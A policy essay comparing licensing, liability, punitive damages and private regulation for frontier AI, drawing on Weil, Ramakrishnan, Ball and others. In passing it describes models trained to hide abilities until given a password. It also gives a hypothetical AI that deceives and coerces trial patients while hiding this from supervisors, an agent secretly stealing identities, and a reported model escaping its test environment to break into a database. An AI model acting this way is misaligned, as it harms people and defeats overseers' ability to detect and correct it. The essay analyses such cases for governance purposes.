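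After approval, the company must periodically test the model again, using the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities. It must also report incidents and tell the agency before retraining the model to fix a safety problem. Inspectors can visit, and the agency can impose fines or suspend or revoke the approval, which does not otherwise expire.

*Certified Safe* rates five of the twelve practical difficulties with licensing as "deep", meaning that the system needs much more work before it can succeed. Two of these concern evidence. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or how to prove that a model meets them, so the licensing procedure is much more developed than the standard it would enforce. The FAA can be specific because engineers understand aircraft and have investigated decades of crashes. It even limits the expected number of casualties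 from certain hazards of commercial space launches to 0.0001. No one can make a comparable calculation for a language model.

Cheating is another serious problem for licensing. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. A developer might do something similar, since researchers have trained models to hide their abilities until they receive a password. A company could also secretly copy an unapproved model and let its own engineers use it. One proposal relies mainly on protecting and rewarding whistleblowers to address this, because a Volkswagen employee finally told regulators about the devices, against his supervisors' instructions.

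The rules cover internal deployment, but they might not have prevented the OpenAI model's escape from a test environment in July 2026. The plan requires companies to run dangerous experiments in protected environments, and OpenAI thought it was doing so. Licensing would have added an outside check on the containment, which might or might not have found the flaw.

### Who wants licences

Several prominent people in AI supported licensing early on. In 2023 Senate testimony, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, called for a licensing system, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries. The public also seemed open to the idea. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent wanted a regulator to approve certain AI systems in advance, and another survey with 70 percent support.

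In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, halt development if a system showed worrying abilities, and demand security that could withstand state hackers. They proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. This partly answers the worry about regulating too early, because a government could pass the law before it was needed. But someone would still have to define the milestones and decide when a model had reached them.

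In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that would have required developers to obtain a licence. To qualify, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing before release, controlling data and reporting incidents, and the regulator could have audited applicants. The senators later moved to a narrower bill.

Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. They could not release a model without complying, or they would be fined at least $1 million a day. Senator Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*,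 presented the bill as a way to force transparency on companies whose risks were going "unchecked and underreported".

The bill does not create a licence, because the model does not have to pass the tests. The ban also covers only access by people outside the company, so a developer could still use the model internally. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements, based on the test results.

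There are good reasons for this order, since the lack of reliable tests is the biggest gap in *Certified Safe*. But nobody could refuse a release in the meantime. The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks it, lists the latest action as referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

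In 2026 the most complete American licensing proposal is Representative Jayapal's, which would license both AI companies and their high-risk systems. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would not require a licence.

### Licences to protect people's rights

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale want licences for a different reason. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that regulators have relied too much on acting after harm, and that this has failed vulnerable people in particular. They would treat a high-risk system as unlawful until its developer showed that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction.

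Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and unfairly marks down people with foreign names. Each rejected applicant loses perhaps a few thousand dollars in wages, which the company could easily pay. But the applicants see only a rejection letter, so hardly any sue. In Shavell's model, liability fails here because the chance of a suit is close to zero, whereas in a pandemic it fails mostly because the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

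This changes what a licence should cover. The hiring software may have taken very little computing power to train, so a rule aimed at the largest models would miss it. But it is easier to test. A regulator can give it thousands of matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the rejections, while nobody has an equally good test for whether a model could help to start a pandemic. However, a regulator of every high-risk use would have to examine thousands of products, whereas a frontier regulator might deal with a handful of models a year.

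### Where to draw the line

A licensing law has to specify who needs a licence. Proposals usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. A company knows this amount before training starts, officials can check it, and companies that can afford to exceed the threshold can probably afford to comply. Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models.

But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.6 × 10^24, and would need no licence. Computing performance per dollar also doubles roughly every two years. Together these trends would cut the cost of matching a $150 million model to about $600,000 in four years. *Certified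 Safe* also cites a similar forecast of about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

If the regulator then lowers the threshold to keep up with the danger, it may have to supervise anyone who owns a few advanced chips, but raising it to keep the workload manageable would leave dangerous models outside the licensing requirement. The Senate bill would make any change difficult, because a new definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

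A threshold based on capability would follow the danger more closely, but it is hard to use for a training licence. Anderljung and colleagues found no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. One alternative they consider is to exempt any model that officials expect to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. But a model trained with less computing power can be stronger if it has better data or a better algorithm. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that regulators would gradually stretch the list of dangerous abilities to cover more and more models.

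Licensing companies instead of individual models would avoid some of these problems. A regulator could supervise every developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever the size of its next model. The licence would naturally cover internal use, security and testing, but it would miss a small company that made a breakthrough cheaply or retrained someone else's model.

The best reply to the threshold objection is that the threshold only has to determine which projects get examined. In *Certified Safe*, the agency uses the amount of computing to identify projects for review, then decides how strict to be based on the model's predicted and measured abilities. Catching too many models does little harm if the regulator can quickly exempt the harmless ones. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and no threshold rules that out.

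### Openly released models

Open release can undermine a training threshold, because a company could publish a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations and someone else could continue the training until the total was well above it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimum requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. That would extend the law to many more developers, including some whose models pose no danger.

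The Senate bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, and defines a developer to include anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a covered model for commercial use. Read literally, the bill would cover a two-person company that downloaded a large open model, retrained it to answer legal questions and sold access to it. The company would have to join the federal program or pay at least $1 million a day. Congress could exempt small modifications, but people also use small modifications to remove safeguards.

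Supporters of licensing generally accept that open models are valuable. Anderljung and colleagues call them an important public good, because they make AI cheaper and let academics study large models and hold developers to account. They compare delaying publication to the way security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it. The comparison is helpful, but a software flaw stops being dangerous once users install the fix. A model that helps people make pathogens may have no equivalent fix, and the delay would then have no obvious end.

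The approval process would also be hard on open models. *Certified Safe* argues that companies should test a model using whatever techniques its users will have, and users of an open model can retrain it freely. The applicant would have to show that the model stayed safe even after strangers tried to make it dangerous. I doubt anybody could show this today for a model with dangerous knowledge, so the rule would amount to a ban on releasing such models openly. But it would not bind a developer abroad who published a similar model.

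### Is licensing feasible or effective?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest objection in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They argue that licensing cannot keep capable models from people who intend harm, because those people will not apply for a licence, training costs are falling fast, and the necessary knowledge is already widespread. They also argue that licensing would leave the market to a few large companies, and that if thousands of products depended on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all. They would put more effort into protecting the targets of attacks, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

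The cost of matching an existing model is falling, but the cost of building the best model has been rising, and *Certified Safe* cites forecasts of $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. Both can be true because a new ability appears first in a very expensive model and spreads to cheap ones later. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues estimated that this usually takes one to two years. A licence could control the first appearance of a dangerous ability, even if it could not stop cheaper models from acquiring it later.

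Licensing can therefore provide mostly delay, and the value of that delay depends on what people do with the time. If a new model can find weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals, a year of exclusive access might give the software's makers enough time to repair most of them. DNA synthesis companies could use the time to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which Anderljung and colleagues recommend anyway. So licensing the models and protecting the targets can work together, and protection is more useful if it starts before the models are widely available.

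The concern about concentration is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues concede that licensing could give more power to the companies that hold licenses, and that these companies could bend the rules in their favor. They suggest subsidies for small developers, active enforcement of competition law and exemptions for low-risk models. Most companies already cannot afford to build a frontier model, so licensing might not exclude many competitors at the very top. But a year's wait for approval could ruin the next few entrants.

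Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. Anderljung and colleagues propose applying US rules to any model available in the United States, since developers will not want to give up American customers. That works for a licence to release a model but much less well for a licence to train one, because a developer could train abroad and apply only when it wanted to sell the model in the United States, by which time somebody might have stolen it.

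Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal partly assumes that highly capable models will remain expensive to build. If millions of people could afford to train one, they write, it might make more sense to regulate how people use the models and to defend against dangerous uses, an approach close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor recommended from the start.

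## The case for putting liability first

A licensing authority has to decide how safe a frontier model must be and what evidence would prove it, and nobody yet knows how to do either well. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees this as a reason to rely mainly on liability. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay for an accident without knowing how the company could have prevented it.

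Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He has since retitled the article, which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027. Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave in February 2026, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, still describes liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

### Why the developer should bear the risk

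A developer can profit from a risk that is bad for the world as a whole. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Weil imagines a company whose model has a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected earnings are $50 billion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80 billion. The expected harm exceeds the expected earnings, but a company that counts only its own losses will take the risk.

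Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates it. For pollution, the charge is usually a tax. Weil thinks a tax suits carbon emissions but would suit AI badly. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Two AI models of the same size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are, so officials would not know how much to tax each one, but a victim can often identify the model that injured her.

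Liability matters most when a model harms people who never bought or used it. Customers who are harmed can switch to a competitor, which gives the developer some reason to protect them. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil points out that third parties have no such influence.

A licence could also stop the company from taking the bet, but officials would need to know more, because they would have to estimate the danger and work out what the company should do about it. The best precaution might be to wait six months for better tools for seeing what happens inside a model, and a regulator might never think of requiring that. A company that will have to pay for the harm can compare the cost of waiting with the damages it expects to avoid. If a six-month delay would cost $200 million and reduce its expected damages by $500 million, it will wait.

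Strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent precautions. A regulator can require every company to use a safety method that already works, but it can't easily require someone to discover a new one. Weil adds that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving a model's safety after release. This criticism is fair of a regulator that never rechecks a product after approving it, but it applies less to the system in *Certified Safe*, which would repeat the tests and could withdraw approval.

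Liability also works when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Before a legislature can pass strict safety rules, enough of its members have to agree that the danger justifies the cost. A liability law can leave that question open, because a company whose models turn out to be harmless will owe no damages.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil would apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced models whose abilities are hard to predict and whose behavior is hard to control. The precedent is the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier developers with people who blast dynamite or keep pet tigers.

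He also wants courts to take a broad view of which harms are foreseeable and to change how they value a death. American courts generally leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim, so damages are lower than the figures regulators use.

Several companies will often have worked on the model. One might train it, another retrain it for a particular job, and another sell it. A judge would decide which of these steps were abnormally dangerous, and the negligence standard would apply to the rest. In most states the victim could collect the full damages from any one liable company, which could then sue the others for their shares.

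Strict liability does not restrain a developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance. Before training, the required coverage would rise with the dangerous abilities the developer expected the model to have, and before release, with those that tests found. A developer could go ahead only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford, or persuaded investors to put up the money instead.

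This is an ex ante control, as Weil acknowledges, and it resembles a licence that an insurer grants. To set the amount, an official would still have to judge how much harm each model could do, but would not have to say which precautions the company should take. Weil regards insurance as an addition to liability, not a substitute. A company that would owe nothing after an accident has little to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably would not work without liability.

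Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently tend to stop at about $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He proposes ordinary damages for harm below a set limit and punitive damages for larger harms. The limit would start low and rise for companies that could show they had more insurance cover.

### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

No company could pay for the largest catastrophes. Weil therefore proposes that when a developer's model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the developer should pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

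He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the patients very ill, and they sue. The system's only goal was to finish one trial, but its developer probably could not have been sure of that beforehand. A system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do far more damage.

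Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each victim should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of all catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the model. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. EP and EA measure how closely the accident is connected to the catastrophic risk.

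Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, which the company can pay for, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which it cannot. N is a millionth of $10 trillion, or $10 million, and CT is a thousandth of $100 million, or $100,000. If the accident happens, the victims' combined loss is 1,000 times CT. Leaving EP and EA aside for now, they receive 1,000 times N in punitive damages, or $10 billion.

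The company therefore has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $10 billion. Its expected payment is $10 million, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe. The punitive damages don't depend on the size of the accident. If it did only $1 million of harm, CP and CT would both be 100 times smaller, and the punitive damages would still be $10 billion.

This works only if CT is the harm the developer should have expected *before* the accident. But at one point Weil describes it as the harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the victims would share only $10 million, the company would expect to pay $10,000, and the incentive would be a thousand times too weak.

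The same problem affects an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil supposes that 100 patients in the clinical trial each lose $100,000, and that the jury finds a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He divides the expected loss of $2 billion among the patients, giving each $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if the developer was certain to have such an accident. If the chance was one in ten, each patient should receive $200 million.

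### Which accidents count

EP and EA limit punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. EP measures how much preventing this kind of accident reduces the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the victims' expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average EP for all the compensable accidents the model might cause.

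Suppose the $100 million accident could happen in two equally likely ways: the model deceives people to finish a task, or it makes an arithmetic mistake. Reducing deception reduces the catastrophic risk in proportion, so its EP is 1, while reducing arithmetic mistakes has no effect on that risk, so its EP is 0. The average is 0.5. Victims of deception would receive $20 billion, twice the earlier amount, and victims of an arithmetic mistake would receive only ordinary compensation. The company's expected payment is still $10 million, but now it can't reduce that payment by teaching the model arithmetic.

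Without this condition, a company could spend its money on preventing small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, and says the formula should therefore put heavy weight on the connection between the two risks. The rest of the formula also helps, because if the company makes the accident ten times rarer without making the catastrophe less likely, the award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion and the expected payment stays the same.

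Juries would have trouble estimating N. Weil suggests that experts list ways the model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each one and how likely it would be to try. Adding up the results would give a minimum estimate, because the experts will have missed some possibilities. The jury could use the accident to decide which possibilities deserve attention, but it would have to estimate their probability from what the developer knew or should have known before it happened.

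That distinction is hard to maintain. Weil also argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator because it has seen how the model failed. Both claims can be true if the failure reveals something the developer should already have noticed, but jurors who have just heard about the deceived patients may conclude that the catastrophe was likely. If the jury puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the $10 billion award becomes $100 billion.

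Weil answers that companies will still take roughly the right amount of care if juries err about equally in both directions. Weil also argues that a regulator deciding how strict to be has to estimate the catastrophic risk too, at least implicitly, and has to do it earlier and with less information.

Another way to limit the jury's discretion is a fixed formula. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one that would increase damages according to how many items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that many of the items would be matters of degree. He would accept a simpler formula than his own if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

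### The exchange in *Lawfare*

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued in the legal publication *Lawfare* that tort law should fill gaps left by other policies. Weil replied there in August that liability should be the centerpiece and that other policies should fill its gaps.

The two sides agree about many of the weaknesses of existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they think it unfair, and that a company can't pay more than it has. Weil accepts this and designed his punitive damages to solve it. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that court decisions will come too slowly to guide developers. Weil answers that a legislature could announce the rules in advance, since companies respond to the damages they expect, not only to those courts have already awarded.

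They also object that liability restrains only companies that expect to cause harm, so those that most underestimate the risk may be the quickest to release models. Weil relies on insurers to correct this. That would work if insurers could judge the risk, but van der Merwe and colleagues think the danger may be too uncertain and too large to insure.

Weil's main criticism of regulation is that officials will make some rules too strict and others too lax. He thinks companies that expected to pay for accidents would adopt most of the good rules anyway. He also objects to copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to buy insurance. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, he argues, but nobody knows how to do that for AI systems of unlimited ability, so developers should bear the risk of the worst accidents. His opponents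 had mentioned the Act only briefly, as an example of how legislation can change liability.

Neither side wants to rely on licensing or liability alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues think lawsuits can adapt to new technology faster than written rules, and that companies will find it harder to influence judges in many states than to influence a single agency. Weil would allow specific safety rules if the statute said they did not displace lawsuits. He also thinks an insurance requirement would work well as part of a licensing system.

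In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil lists several problems that lawsuits handle badly, including election interference, governments' own use of AI, and harm by foreign developers with no assets in the victim's country. Lawsuits also can't deal with very indirect harm. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI then rushed to release something dangerous, nobody could reasonably sue Meta. Weil thinks that kind of harm might justify regulating open release directly.

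Safety research is another gap. Companies do too little of it because a company that finds a way to make everyone's models safer usually receives only part of the benefit. Weil would subsidize this research. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different solution, in which frontier developers would share liability for each other's catastrophic failures. A company that might have to pay for a competitor's accident has a reason to give the competitor its best safety tools.

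The main disagreement is about catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues are right that existing liability law gives companies too little reason to prevent them, as Weil acknowledges. His case for making liability the centerpiece holds only if courts would award the punitive damages he proposes and smaller accidents would usually come before large ones. Ramakrishnan has since put more emphasis on the need for prior regulation.

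### Negligence or strict liability

Weil thinks negligence is too narrow for frontier AI. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether he was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have driven a smaller car. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI company used the standard safety methods, but probably not whether it should have built such a model at all. And if nobody knows how to make the model safe, the victim can't name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury.

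Products liability would not help an injured plaintiff much, because her most likely claim is that the model had a defective design. To prove that, she would have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury.

According to Ramakrishnan, most legal scholars who have written about AI liability also want to replace negligence wholly or partly. He defends negligence, largely because strict liability for all misuse would make developers pay in cases like the novice programmer who steals cryptocurrency. Courts do not treat ordinary sellers this way, and American courts have even held that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have driving licences.

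His other main argument is that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model that finds weaknesses in software would earn its developer $1 billion and save other people $5 billion by helping them repair their systems. Criminals would also use it to do $2 billion of damage, even with every reasonable safeguard. Releasing the model would leave society $4 billion better off. Under negligence, the developer would release it and earn $1 billion, but under strict liability it would lose $1 billion by doing so and would therefore not release it.

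Weil would correct this with subsidies. If the government paid the developer a little over $1 billion to release the model, strict liability would work better than negligence, because the developer would gain from every further safeguard that was worth its cost. But officials would have to estimate the public benefit of each model, and they may be no better at that than at estimating the risk. Henry and colleagues find the same problem in their model of testing and withdrawal, but they conclude instead that damages should sometimes be lower than the harm.

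Strict liability can also be narrower. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 for cases in which the user is innocent. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. The developer would then be liable, even if it had been careful.

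Under this bill, the developer would not have to pay for the harm done by the cryptocurrency thief, because the thief intended it. For the same reason, it would not have to pay if terrorists used a model to make a pathogen. The victims would need some other claim, such as negligence. So the bill avoids the difficulty with misuse by excluding one of the dangers that most worry supporters of licensing.

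Ramakrishnan would help the victims of the identity theft by changing negligence law. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, they could take the case to a jury without any other evidence that the company was careless. A stronger version would make the company prove that it had been careful. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to some conduct by its model that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, even if the victim lost only money. The remaining difference is that a company that had taken every known precaution could still win under Ramakrishnan's rule but would have to pay under the Rhode Island bill.

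Other lawyers favor a mixture. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability might be valuable where carelessness is especially hard to prove. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different kinds of AI harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance too expensive.

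### Would courts award the damages?

Weil thinks calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous would be a modest extension of existing law. Without new legislation, though, he thinks courts probably won't do it unless someone persuades them that AI is much riskier than other software.

The punitive damages he proposes would be a much larger change. Courts now award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Courts have no precedent for charging a company for harm that did not happen. They also can't make an exception only for AI, so they would have to change the rules for every kind of case.

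The Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has interpreted its guarantee of due process as limiting how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary compensation. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial example and 100 to 1 in the $10 billion case. If the accident in the $10 billion case had done only $1 million of harm, the ratio would be 10,000 to 1.

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago for a simpler change, in which punitive damages would make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes a lawsuit. Courts did not adopt it, and Weil told Filan that he should not expect them to adopt his proposal either. Many lawyers think punitive damages are meant to condemn bad behavior, so punishing a careful company seems wrong to them. Weil suggests putting part of the money into a fund for AI safety, which would at least avoid giving $20 million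 to a patient who lost $100,000.

A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks a statute might also reduce the constitutional problem, because it would give companies fair warning. But relying on a statute weakens one of the attractions of liability, which is that ordinary negligence law already applies to frontier AI. Weil's method of dealing with catastrophes needs new legislation, just as licensing does.

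In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, sets out a model bill that adopts part of his approach. The bill would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies.

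The institute's summary includes civil penalties but no insurance requirement or damages for near misses. The clinical trial, with 100 sick patients and $10 million of harm, would fall below every threshold. A $10 trillion disaster would exceed any developer's assets. The bill would therefore make the most difference to disasters that meet a threshold but that a company could still pay for.

### Would small accidents come first?

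Weil's proposal depends on developers believing, when they decide whether to release a model, that a smaller accident for which they would have to pay is much more likely than a catastrophe. Smaller accidents need not be common, but the rarer they are, the larger the award must be. The table shows the necessary award for the $10 trillion catastrophe and for human extinction, each with a one-in-a-million chance, if a life is worth $10 million.

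| Chance of a compensable accident | Award if the risk is a $10 trillion loss | Award if the risk is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $8 quadrillion |

A developer worth $1 trillion could pay every award in the middle column, though the last would take everything it had. It could pay the award for extinction risk only if the chance of a smaller accident was at least 8 percent. So punitive damages can extend liability to much larger disasters than ordinary damages can, but they are still limited by what the developer can pay.

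This limit also weakens Weil's argument that juries' mistakes will even out. A company pays too little when a jury awards far too little, but it pays only what it has when a jury awards far more than it owns. The average payment is then too low, even if the average award is right.

Filan raised a more basic worry, that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible without getting caught, leaving no small accidents to learn from. Weil replied that some systems will try to seize resources and fail, and others will reveal their dishonesty because they care only about a short task. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and a developer could not be sure which it had built. But Weil said he did not know how closely small and large accidents were related.

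The OpenAI model that broke into another company's database in July 2026 is some evidence for his view. The damage was small compared with what a more capable system might do, and the cause was worrying. But one incident isn't enough to tell how often warnings will come first. That model also acted on its own, and misuse by people may be different. A group that wanted to start a pandemic might experiment quietly, injure nobody, and succeed at the first attempt. Even if an early attempt failed and made a few people ill, the victims' lawyers would have to find out that someone had caused the illness deliberately, and then which model the group had used.

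## The case for combining prior checks with liability

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has defended both approaches. In September 2024 he wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". In his 2026 article, he called a strong system of regulation before harm "urgently required".

He still wants lawsuits, and he explains in a footnote why his view of detailed rules changed. In 2024 he thought such rules were premature because researchers understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. He writes that researchers still understand little, but the dangerous abilities are now emerging.

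So one of his old objections to regulation still stands. Ramakrishnan's answer is to legally require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and to give independent people, either officials or private firms, the power to check that they do it diligently and competently. A regulator can sometimes tell that a company did not look hard enough without knowing what a more thorough search would have found.

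### Why lawsuits can discourage a company from looking

A victim who sues a developer needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Suppose engineers wonder whether their new model could help a novice make a pathogen. If they test it and find that it could, and the company releases it with imperfect safeguards, their report will be the best evidence against the company after an attack. If they never run the test, the victims will have to argue that they should have. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer that they not run it.

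Negligence law also encourages testing, because a court can find a company careless for failing to test. But that threat is weak if no other developer runs the test. Ramakrishnan thinks any rule that makes companies pay compensation will discourage some investigation and disclosure, in every industry. The effect worries him more in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the frontier companies that hardly anyone else can investigate if they don't.

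He adds that liability could make a company *more* reckless after a disaster if it can't pay the claims. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces $300 billion in claims because its model shut down a power grid. The case will take years, and if nothing changes the owners will lose everything. Meanwhile, the company could rush out a new model that has a one-in-ten chance of earning $300 billion and a nine-in-ten chance of causing a second disaster. If the launch succeeds, the company can pay the victims and the owners keep $100 billion. If it fails, the owners are no worse off, because they were already going to lose everything.

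Ramakrishnan argues that a government bailout would not remove the temptation to risk a second launch, because the executives deciding would still expect to lose money, status and power if the company failed. Negligence liability reduces the temptation slightly, since the company might win the first case and would not want the jury to hear about new recklessness. A regulator with the power to stop the second launch would address the problem directly.

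### Four penalties for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislatures could make to liability law. Each would apply only after a victim had won a lawsuit.

| What the developer failed to do | What it would face |
|---|---|
| Discover and disclose the harmful incident, or make reasonable efforts to do so | Damages above the victim's loss, payable to the victim or the government |
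| Employ competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically | Damages above the victim's loss, payable to the victim or the government |
| Employ such outsiders, where the harm was catastrophic | Personal liability for its officers and directors |
| Use a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented a catastrophe | Penalties or extra damages, and personal liability for its officers and directors |

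Extra damages would discourage companies from hiding incidents only if they were large enough. Suppose a model does $1 million of harm, and the victim has a 90 percent chance of winning if the company discloses the incident but only a 10 percent chance if it keeps quiet. Disclosure costs the company $900,000 on average, and silence costs it $100,000. For silence to cost more, a court would have to award more than $9 million in total whenever it caught a company that had hidden such an incident.

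Personal liability would threaten the savings, as well as the shares, of the people who decide whether to take the risk. It would not compensate the victims of a pandemic, since no executive has trillions of dollars. The rule about other developers' precautions would help useful safeguards spread, because once one company had adopted a safeguard, its competitors would be taking a legal risk by ignoring it. The rule might also lead companies to copy safeguards that do little, although the requirement that the precaution could have prevented the catastrophe would limit this.

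Ramakrishnan thinks the four penalties deserve consideration but doubts they would be enough. They do nothing about harm that no one traces to a model, because no one wins a lawsuit over it. So he would rely heavily on prior regulation and keep lawsuits as a backstop, in case the companies gain too much influence over the regulator or the regulator knows too little.

### Ball's private regulators

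Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has written with Ramakrishnan about regulating AI companies, would combine the two methods differently. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that developers submit to private regulators and in return gain protection from some lawsuits.

A legislature would create a commission of officials and appointed experts to license private bodies. The commission would judge whether each body was technically competent and independent of the industry, but would not write safety rules. Each body would publish its own standards and audit its member developers once a year. Developers could choose which body to join, or join none and remain under ordinary law. A certified developer would have a safe harbour from all tort claims over harm caused by others misusing its models.

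The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, claims under statutes such as civil rights laws, or harm from the company's own use of a model. If OpenAI had held a certificate in July 2026, it could still have been sued by the company whose database its escaped model broke into.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, because he expects competition to keep costs down and produce new methods of oversight. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. He therefore proposes that if a body negligently overlooked violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a body that certified careless ones. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. It may be impractical with only a handful of frontier developers, because the commission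 might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of them and expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

The private bodies would also need experts, many of whom would come from the companies these bodies audit and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making these experts sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. The problem already exists among organizations that test models for dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier companies founded and largely staff many of the leading ones, and that these organizations depend on the companies for access to the models.

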